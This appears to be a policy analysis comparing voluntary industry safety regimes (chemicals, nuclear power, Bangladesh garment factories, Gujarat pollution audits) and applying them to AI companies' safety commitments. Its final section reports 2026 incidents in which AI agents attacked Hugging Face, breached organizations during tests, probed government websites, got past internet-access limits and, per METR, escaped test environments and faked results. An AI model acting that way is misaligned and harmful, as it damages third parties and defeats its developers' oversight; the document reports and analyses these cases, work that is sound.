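At least one of the table's estimates for members must also be badly off. Every accident in the second row is also in the first, so members could not have had 6.70 of the narrower kind and only 4.31 in total. When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the program, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. There is therefore better evidence that accidents fell than of how far they fell.

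The results may differ because an explosion harms the plant's owner, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. An explosion can wreck equipment and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, whereas cutting pollution often requires new equipment. Many of the toxic releases were also unregulated, so reducing them did not necessarily save the company money.

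The researchers put the property damage from an accident at $26 million. Preventing 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year would therefore save an owner about $170,000 per plant, or about $780,000 using the larger estimate. The true savings are probably smaller, since some accidents, such as falls, can hospitalize people without damaging the plant. But even a fraction of that sum gives an owner a reason to prevent accidents without a code.

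Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that owners needed a program to do what was already profitable because chief executives had given it too little attention. The program required chief executives to sign their company's annual report, and at quarterly regional meetings those from leading companies pressed the others to follow the codes. Both practices gave chief executives more reason to find out whether a plant was skipping its safety checks.

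The explanation is plausible, but one program's results are not enough to establish it. Accidents and pollution differ in several other ways. For example, an accident that puts three people in the hospital is hard to hide, while companies estimate their own toxic releases. Accidents also injure workers and neighbors, so plant owners do not bear all of the harm.

Members may not have kept their advantage. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the program helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

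The law was catching up with the program. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency issued new rules for preventing chemical accidents. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that laws and regulations covered 13% of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. The program did not prevent those rules, and some of its practices may have been a basis for them.

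### What outside auditors changed

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996. Staff from other companies checked whether a member had suitable management systems, but did not measure its emissions or look for breaches of the law. When the Public Interest Research Group repeated its telephone test in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the information the program required.

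In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited auditors visit the company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it has a system for setting goals, measuring its performance and correcting problems. The company must show progress, but certification does not require any particular level of emissions.

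The change allowed researchers to compare members before and after certification while using non-members to account for whatever else was happening in the industry. This is called a difference-in-differences estimate:

effect of certification = change among members − change among non-members.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) applied this method to 821 plants for the years 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In the 2013 draft of their study, emissions were falling at both groups of plants, and certification did not significantly change how fast they fell at members' plants.

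*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification had no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents either.

Both studies accounted for self-selection, and neither found the improvement that the auditors were supposed to bring. Certification may still have had a small benefit, which would be hard to detect, particularly for rare events such as serious accidents.

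One possible reason is that the auditors checked the management system, not its results. A company can have clear goals and good records and still emit as much as before. Some studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modeled its certification, are more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and Toffel in 2006 found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than others, though another 2005 study found no such link. Companies usually choose to get ISO 14001 certification, while Responsible Care required all its members to get certified. A willing company may make better use of an audit than one that needs the certificate to stay in its trade association.

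The industry reports much better results. Chris Jahn, president of the American Chemistry Council, said 2023 was its members' safest year yet, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program*. Members recorded no deaths and an injury rate of 0.64, down from 0.74 the year before. Jahn credited the program's evolution and the training it provides. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and greenhouse gas emissions relative to output by 14%.

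These figures may well be accurate, but the association does not compare its members with other companies, so the figures cannot show what the program contributed. In the 1990s, the whole industry's emissions fell by almost half, and membership did not explain the improvement.

### Programs with government sponsors

Governments have also run voluntary programs. In 1991, through its 33/50 program, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Maxwell and colleagues studied the same chemicals.

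Researchers still disagree about whether 33/50 worked. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes the start of the dispute. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that the program led to significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that this effect disappears once the analysis accounts for changes over time.

Suppose a program's participants cut their releases from 100 tons to 70, while non-participants cut theirs from 50 tons to 35. A researcher who looks only at participants sees a 30% reduction and may credit the program. But non-participants also achieved a 30% reduction, so something else, such as new technology or fear of a law, may have reduced everyone's releases.

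The results also depend on how researchers measure pollution. Gamper-Rabindran weighted each chemical by its danger to health and found in 2006 that, in several key industries, participants did not reduce their releases more than non-participants did. A company can meet a target set in pounds by cutting a less harmful chemical and leaving a more dangerous one alone.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, treated 33/50 as a test of what companies do when a program gives them no special reason to take part, and again found it ineffective. Innes and Sam concluded that the program did reduce pollution, and examined its connection with law enforcement. If companies expected fewer inspections in return for taking part, they had an unofficial reward, and 33/50 would be poor evidence of what goodwill alone can achieve.

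The results of the American ski industry's Sustainable Slopes program, which asked resorts to adopt environmental principles, are less open to dispute. Rivera, de Leon and Koerber evaluated it in 2006 and found no evidence that participating resorts performed better than others. Like the early version of Responsible Care, the program relied on participants to monitor themselves.

Much of this evidence is old. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado complained in 2013 that the American debate relied on data from the 1990s and on programs that had since ended or changed. Their study of certification extended the evidence to 2010, but programs could have improved since then. Results from one country also may not apply to another. For example, a chapter in *Voluntary Codes* describes Canada's version of Responsible Care as more rigorous than some others.

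### Which designs changed conduct

The best evidence that such codes help comes from accident prevention in the early years of Responsible Care. Companies stood to gain from fewer accidents, senior executives had to answer to their peers, and a federal agency could already punish unsafe plants. A voluntary program may be useful in such cases because managers sometimes neglect measures that would benefit their companies.

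The pollution results are worse because the program asked companies to spend money mainly for other people's benefit, without specifying how much they had to achieve. Certification added independent auditors but did not fix that problem. Auditing partly met one or two of the test's five conditions, but the industry still wrote the standard and members could still leave. None of these studies evaluates a program with strict pollution limits and automatic penalties, so they do not show how much each missing condition would have contributed.

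King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not belong to the industry. They contrast the chemical companies with operators of nuclear power plants, whose own safety body was backed by a federal regulator. Campaigners and journalists might also apply pressure, but only if they can find out what each company is doing.

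That is difficult even in a well-measured industry. King and Lenox had ten years of plant-by-plant reports because Congress had required them, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without those reports, outsiders would have known that the chemical industry had a safety program and that its chief executives signed a progress report every year, but not that members' emissions were falling no faster than nonmembers'.

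## What made some private safety regimes work

King and Lenox thought that nuclear power's private safety body had the backing of a federal regulator, which the chemical industry's code lacked. Clothing brands in Bangladesh and a pollution regulator in India later found other ways to make private inspections effective. In each case, someone had a reason to look for problems and the power to act on them.

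### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

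The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 prepared for two weeks, spent two weeks at the plant, and reviewed its findings for another week or two. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from the industry, and those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the company that owned the plant.

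The inspectors watched how people did their jobs, including how operators handled simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged a box-ticking approach.

INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operating companies and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other executives might offer to lend staff to the company with the poor grade, since an accident at its plant would hurt their companies too.

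The grades also affected companies' insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the industry owns, covered damage to the plants themselves and charged less for plants with top grades. A company that left INPO had to tell the insurer promptly and show how it would replace INPO's oversight. No company had ever left, but according to the oil spill commission, the insurer's board would quickly have discussed canceling the coverage of any that did.

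All the companies paid for INPO in proportion to the number of reactors they owned, so no single company could punish an inspector by taking its business elsewhere. The industry as a whole could still weaken INPO, since chief executives dominated its board. The money also let INPO match industry salaries and hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

INPO did not publish its assessments. It met four times a year with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and notified the NRC if it found serious problems at a plant. The NRC also inspected plants itself and could order a reactor to shut down. Rees argued that INPO's authority over its members depended partly on the NRC.

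INPO now also monitors plants between inspections. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO collects data on everything from individual components to the number of events at a plant, and companies can compare their results with the rest of the industry's.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's part in the shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much influence it had and the limits of that influence. The main record is a letter dated January 11, 1988, from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988), which said that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues" but that management accepted full responsibility.

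INPO inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. They returned a year later, and INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade. Pate warned the chief executive in writing and in person. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for violations caused by operators' errors. After another inspection that October, INPO raised the grade to 4.

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They saw serious misconduct and told management, which did not fix it, so they told the NRC. According to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the NRC checked some of what it had heard and ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987. Witnesses later told the company's investigators that operators had slept and played video games on duty, and that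 on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep.

The Peach Bottom plant stayed open for about 15 months after INPO first gave it a grade of 5, until the NRC ordered it to shut down, although the oil spill commission wrote in its 2011 report that a 5 triggers a shutdown. The insurer also had reason to know about the problems, because it had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's evaluations of the company's plants.

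INPO had more success with the company's leaders. Pate told the board that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the company to give copies of his letter to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's other owners. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, reports that the company's president, John Austin, resigned on February 3, 1988, after the criticism became public. The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to remove the company's leaders.

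Pate also had to argue for information that INPO could miss even after weeks of inspecting the plant, such as what happened on a night shift. When he asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation in December 1987, managers resisted strongly before agreeing to let one INPO manager read them at headquarters. The misconduct was more widespread than they had told him.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

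American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses also fell a great deal.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers cannot make the comparison between members and non-members that they made for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, many reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. A 2014 study by the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not worsen at these reactors and improved on some measures.

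Much of the evidence also comes from people inside the industry. Pate and Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, testified to the oil spill commission, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission wrote only that the industry had "reportedly" achieved significant results. Rees's history and the Peach Bottom letter are better evidence of how INPO put pressure on companies than of how many accidents it prevented.

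A reactor owner also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. A meltdown destroys the owner's plant and may end its competitors' business. The oil spill commission points out that public reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades. Self-interest may also explain why Responsible Care did more to prevent accidents than to prevent pollution.

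Offshore drilling had plenty of expertise but nothing like INPO. Its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote many of the safety standards the government adopted and also lobbied against new rules. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. It concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it.

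### A contract after Rana Plaza

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Western clothing brands had relied on social audits, which are brief inspections of working conditions such as pay, hours and child labor. Auditors had visited factories in the building, but their job did not include checking its structural safety. In September 2012, a fire had killed more than 250 workers at a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, weeks after the factory received a certificate for good working conditions.

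A factory or its customers typically paid for these audits, and workers rarely saw the results. A brand that received a bad report could press the factory to improve, buy elsewhere or do nothing, and nobody outside the company could force it to act.

Within weeks of the collapse, brands began signing the Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety with the international union federations IndustriALL and UNI. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* describes it as the first agreement that legally bound brands to make their contractors remove fire, structural and electrical hazards. The Accord covered factories with 2.5 million workers.

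The Accord hired its own engineers and published their reports. The engineers worked under a chief inspector whom the brands could not dismiss on their own. The brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and they had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work. Unions and brands had equal votes on the committee that ran the Accord, and either side could take a dispute to arbitration, a private hearing whose result courts can enforce.

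The unions used that right in 2016 to bring cases against two brands, one of which they accused of not making its factories fix hazards promptly (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Settlement agreement reached with one fashion brand in arbitration case*, 2017). The first brand settled in December 2017. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories (IndustriALL). The other $300,000 went to the two unions for a fund to support workers (Rushe, *Unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladesh textile factory safety*, 2018).

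These cases also show how hard it can be to enforce a contract. The repair money came to roughly $13,000 per factory at most, and the second case took up two years of a five-year agreement. Lawyers at Covington & Burling represented the unions for free. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret, as Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* explains, so shoppers could not punish the brands. Even without pressure from shoppers, both brands met the terms of their settlements, and the tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, according to IndustriALL (2018).

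### The Accord and the Alliance

Several large North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign the Accord. Gap objected to the legal liability it might face. In July 2013 the companies set up their own program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published repair plans and cut off suppliers that failed to make progress. But unions did not sign the agreement and could not take a member company to arbitration for breaking it.

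The two programs reported similar results. By the time the first Accord expired in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found on initial inspections, by the Accord's own count. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed that December. The higher figure does not show that the Alliance did better, because it had more time and far fewer factories, and it could raise its percentage by dropping factories that did not cooperate. Some factories also supplied members of both programs, so each program could benefit from the other's pressure.

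Even so, the Alliance's figures suggest that the Accord's arbitration clause was not the only reason factories repaired their buildings. Both programs relied on factories' need to keep their customers. A large buyer can get a factory to install a fire door by threatening to leave, whether or not the buyer has signed a contract with a union.

The clause made more difference to the brands. Alliance brands could put pressure on their factories, but workers had little power over a brand that didn't. Under the Accord, unions could take such a brand to a tribunal, and they did so twice. Repair percentages do not measure how many other brands did more for their factories because they knew unions could do this.

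Two studies give some evidence on outcomes. In a randomized trial published in 2024, Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance in 84 factories. The Alliance enforced a law requiring safety committees of workers and managers in a randomly chosen group of them. Those factories complied more and showed small improvements in safety, without cutting jobs or wages. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries and found that conditions for garment workers improved after Rana Plaza. Their study cannot separate the effects of the Accord, the Alliance and the government's own reforms.

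### Assigning auditors at random

Researchers have tested the independence of auditors more directly in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor that files false reports can lose its license, and the regulator can fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity.

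Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these rules did not produce honest reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

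1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without telling the plants in advance.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading of each pollutant with the repeat reading:

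error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings.

Measuring errors in standard deviations, which show how widely readings normally vary, makes them comparable across pollutants. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air pollution separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the bonus did not change the scheme's cost.

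Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat readings at these plants put the share at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

The changes reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system.

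Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the decline was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Without their most extreme readings, it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly. The regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but it threatened to close or disconnect plants more than 70% of the time when their readings were over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore led to cleaner water mainly where a plant had reason to fear the regulator's response.

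The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. Two years is also a short time, and auditors might eventually find ways to collude with the people who check them. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator had helped plan the study from the start. A less willing regulator might have ignored the better reports.

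### Why the changes depend on each other

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that some of the changes would do little alone, and a simple model shows why.

Let *F* be the future business an auditor can win by being lenient, and *B* any bribe the plant offers. Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *D* the auditor's loss if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money lies if

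*F* + *B* > *d* × *D*.

Suppose *F* is 60,000 rupees and *D* is 500,000. If *d* is only 1%, the expected loss from lying is 5,000 rupees, less than *F*, so the auditor lies without any bribe. The table shows the smallest bribe that would work when the regulator assigns auditors, which reduces *F* to zero, or repeats enough readings to raise *d* to 20%.

| System | Bribe needed for a false report |
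|---|---|
| Plants choose their auditors, few checks | None |
| Random assignment only | More than 5,000 rupees |
| Repeat readings only | More than 40,000 rupees |
| Both | More than 100,000 rupees |

Each change makes lying more expensive, and their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. A plant with enough to lose could still pay the bribe, so a heavier penalty for pollution may produce more false reports if the auditor is easy to bribe.

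### Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Brazilian law required an outside engineer to certify that such dams were stable, and a mine could not keep using a dam without a certificate. The dam's owner, the mining company Vale, had hired the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which certified the dam twice in 2018.

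TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for one way the dam might fail, meaning it was only 9% stronger than the load on it. Engineers usually wanted at least 1.3. According to prosecutors, Vale had replaced an earlier firm that declined to certify the dam. One of the engineers who signed the certification told police he had felt under pressure because his firm might lose its contract. TÜV SÜD has denied responsibility for the collapse.

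The arrangement closely resembled Gujarat's old system. The law required an audit and set a heavy penalty for failing it, but the owner chose the auditor. The penalty gave Vale a strong reason to get a certificate, and it could get one by finding a firm willing to sign. The same problem arises if an AI company hires its outside evaluator and can replace it.

Investors, the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry group, responded with a Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. Tailings are the waste left after a company extracts metal from ore. Under the standard's 77 requirements, a company must make a senior executive accountable for its tailings dams, publish information about them and have independent experts review the most dangerous ones.

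The council's members promised to meet the standard at their most dangerous dams by August 2023 and at the rest by August 2025, but many mining companies do not belong to the council. Members' reports of their own compliance deserve the same caution as the reports chemical executives once signed for Responsible Care. The standard's sponsors launched a separate institute in January 2025 to oversee independent assessments. But a dam's owner still appoints the experts who review it, so the standard does not fully remove the conflict of interest that existed at Brumadinho.

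### Which features mattered

The table applies the five-part test to the three regimes and to the certification of the Brumadinho dam.

| | INPO | Bangladesh Accord | Gujarat trial | Brumadinho certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside standard | Partly. The industry wrote it, but no single company could change it. | Yes. Brands had to agree it with unions. | Yes. The law set the limits. | Partly. Engineers had room to decide what margin was enough. |
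| Information the company does not control | Mostly. Inspectors spent two weeks on site, but companies held some records. | Mostly. Engineers published reports on factories, but brands' own conduct was harder to see. | Mostly. Engineers repeated readings unannounced, but plants knew when audits would happen. | No. The auditor relied heavily on the owner. |
| Independent judge | Partly. Inspectors came from other companies, and chief executives ran the board. | Yes. Arbitrators decided disputes. | Yes. Plants could not choose or pay their auditor. | No. The owner hired the auditor. |
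| Consequence the company cannot waive | Yes, with the insurer and the NRC. | Yes. Courts could enforce an award. | Yes. The regulator could fine or close a plant. | Yes, but only if the auditor refused to sign. |
| No exit at will | Yes, in practice. Leaving put insurance at risk. | Yes, until the agreement expired. | Mostly. The law required audits, but about three in ten plants filed none. | Yes. The law required a certificate. |

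The Brumadinho certificate does well on the last two conditions, which many voluntary programs fail, but this did not help because the penalty depended on a judgment that the owner could influence. Responsible Care had the opposite problem after 2005, with independent auditors but no emissions limit for them to enforce.

INPO had no fully independent judge, but its inspectors could be frank about another company's plant because an accident there would hurt their own employers. Clothing brands had less reason to police each other, since a fire at one brand's supplier does not shut down its competitors. Unions took on that role because their members worked in the buildings. In Gujarat, researchers had to create the incentive by paying auditors more for accurate readings.

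All three regimes also depended on public authority. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom, courts could enforce the Accord's arbitration awards, and Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a plant. These cases offer little support for the idea that a private regime can work without government backing, though they don't prove that such backing is necessary.

### Joining freely and leaving at a cost

Brands signed the Accord voluntarily, and companies founded INPO themselves. This did not weaken either regime, because members could not easily leave when the rules became expensive.

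Suppose a brand signs an agreement because it expects to spend $5 million on factory repairs and to protect $8 million in sales while customers are angry. Two years later the anger has faded, so staying in the agreement protects only $1 million in sales, and the remaining repairs will cost $3 million. The brand will leave if it can do so without penalty, but it will stay and pay for the repairs if leaving would bring a $4 million arbitration award against it.

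A contract can also stay in force after public anger fades. The Accord's unions used the anger of May 2013 to secure a legal right that they could still enforce in 2016, when few shoppers were thinking about Rana Plaza.

When entry is voluntary, a company that expects to break its promises has good reason to avoid an agreement it cannot leave, and a weaker alternative makes avoiding it easier. Companies that disliked the Accord's legal liability could join the Alliance and still tell customers that they were making factories safer. INPO avoided this problem because every nuclear operator joined and the insurer expected them to stay.

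The length of the commitment also matters. The first Accord expired on May 31, 2018, leaving every brand free to leave. Nearly 200 signed its successor, which took effect the next day, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). The Bangladeshi government wanted the foreign inspectors to leave, and in 2020 a new council took over their work in the country. Factory owners received a third of the seats on its board, alongside brands and unions. Brands later signed another binding agreement with the unions, but factory owners now had a say in running the inspections.

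## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The unions behind the Bangladesh Accord could take a brand to arbitration if they thought it had broken its promises, but nobody outside an AI company has a similar right under the safety commitments these companies have made since 2023. Anyone checking whether the companies have kept those commitments has to start with what the companies publish.

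### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether outside experts test the company's models, and another is whether the company has a program to detect insider threats.

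A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise. Only documents available by the end of 2024 counted. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had only five months to produce evidence, came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments better fit what those companies already did.

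Companies scored highest on marking sound and images as AI-generated, averaging 92.2%. But half of the companies got full marks because they did not make models that produce sound or images, so the commitment did not apply to them. The other half averaged 83.9%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing nonpublic information with the government, which they did through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

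A company can keep its promises and still score low, because the scoring gives no credit for undisclosed work. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. A company that did 27 of the 30 things but published evidence of only 15 would score 50%, while one that did 20 and published evidence of them all would score 67%.

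The scores are also a poor guide to safety. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been doing these things anyway.

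None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company can control its own models during internal tests. The commitments mainly covered making products safe before release, so a company could have kept all eight and still had an incident like those of summer 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made promises that were stricter on paper. Each would publish a safety framework that explains which risks the company considers intolerable and what it will do as its models approach them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself.

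OpenAI (2025) published an account of its own progress shortly before the next summit, in Paris. It said it remained committed to its promises and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". OpenAI had published that framework in December 2023, five months before Seoul, so the promise did not prompt it. The update resembles the progress reports that chemical executives signed for Responsible Care, because the company assessed itself.

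Outside researchers have since graded 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified the level of capability at which the company would pause development.

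These grades measure documents, and a company with a weak framework may still behave carefully. But the missing thresholds matter more than most gaps, because no one can show that a company broke its promise to stop if it never said when it would stop.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more definite promise before Seoul. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of safety precautions for increasingly dangerous models. Under the policy, if its models became more capable than its precautions could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the precautions caught up, regardless of what other companies did.

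The third version of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had added a related condition to its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

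Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops and its competitors do not, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument. The problem is the same as that of the ten polluting firms, except that the firm that keeps its promise may also fall behind permanently.

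The new policy also added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a published roadmap for its safety work. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read a draft of the policy. He welcomed the reports but worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

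Critics can accept Anthropic's reasoning and still object that the company could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it already had competitors. The pledge was useful to outsiders because it applied even when stopping would set the company back. In the earlier inequality, *G*, the gain from breaking a promise, grows as competitors get closer, so a pledge that applies only when the company is well ahead covers only the cases where *G* is small.

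Anthropic announced the change to its promise, and people who disliked it could say so. The episode is still strong evidence of how easily a company can leave a voluntary commitment, because Anthropic removed its best-known constraint by publishing a new version of a document and didn't need any outsider's agreement.

Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with the February change, because someone can think a pause by one company is useless and still sincerely want all of them to pause. But Anthropic made new promises that month without waiting for other companies, so it evidently still saw value in making some promises alone.

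### What companies disclosed in the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond the limits of tests or training and reached other people's computer systems. Neither company intended this.

The table shows when the main incidents happened and how the public learned of them. The dates come from news agencies and the companies' reports, including OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

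| Incident | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, and published a full report on August 26. |
| Anthropic's models breached three organizations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30. |
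| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed this by September 25. |
| An OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training | September 20 | OpenAI reported it by September 25. |

Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known incident, reported it before OpenAI did. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, which suggests poor monitoring but not concealment. Anthropic announced its own breaches about two weeks after Hugging Face went public and, in the longest case, three months or more after the breach began. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Even an honest company cannot disclose what it does not notice its agents doing, so poor monitoring lowers *p*, the chance that outsiders learn of a lapse, just as concealment would.

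Nobody knows how complete the list is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* (2026) reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The two counts cover different companies and probably use different definitions, and the second is an allegation that OpenAI can contest in court.

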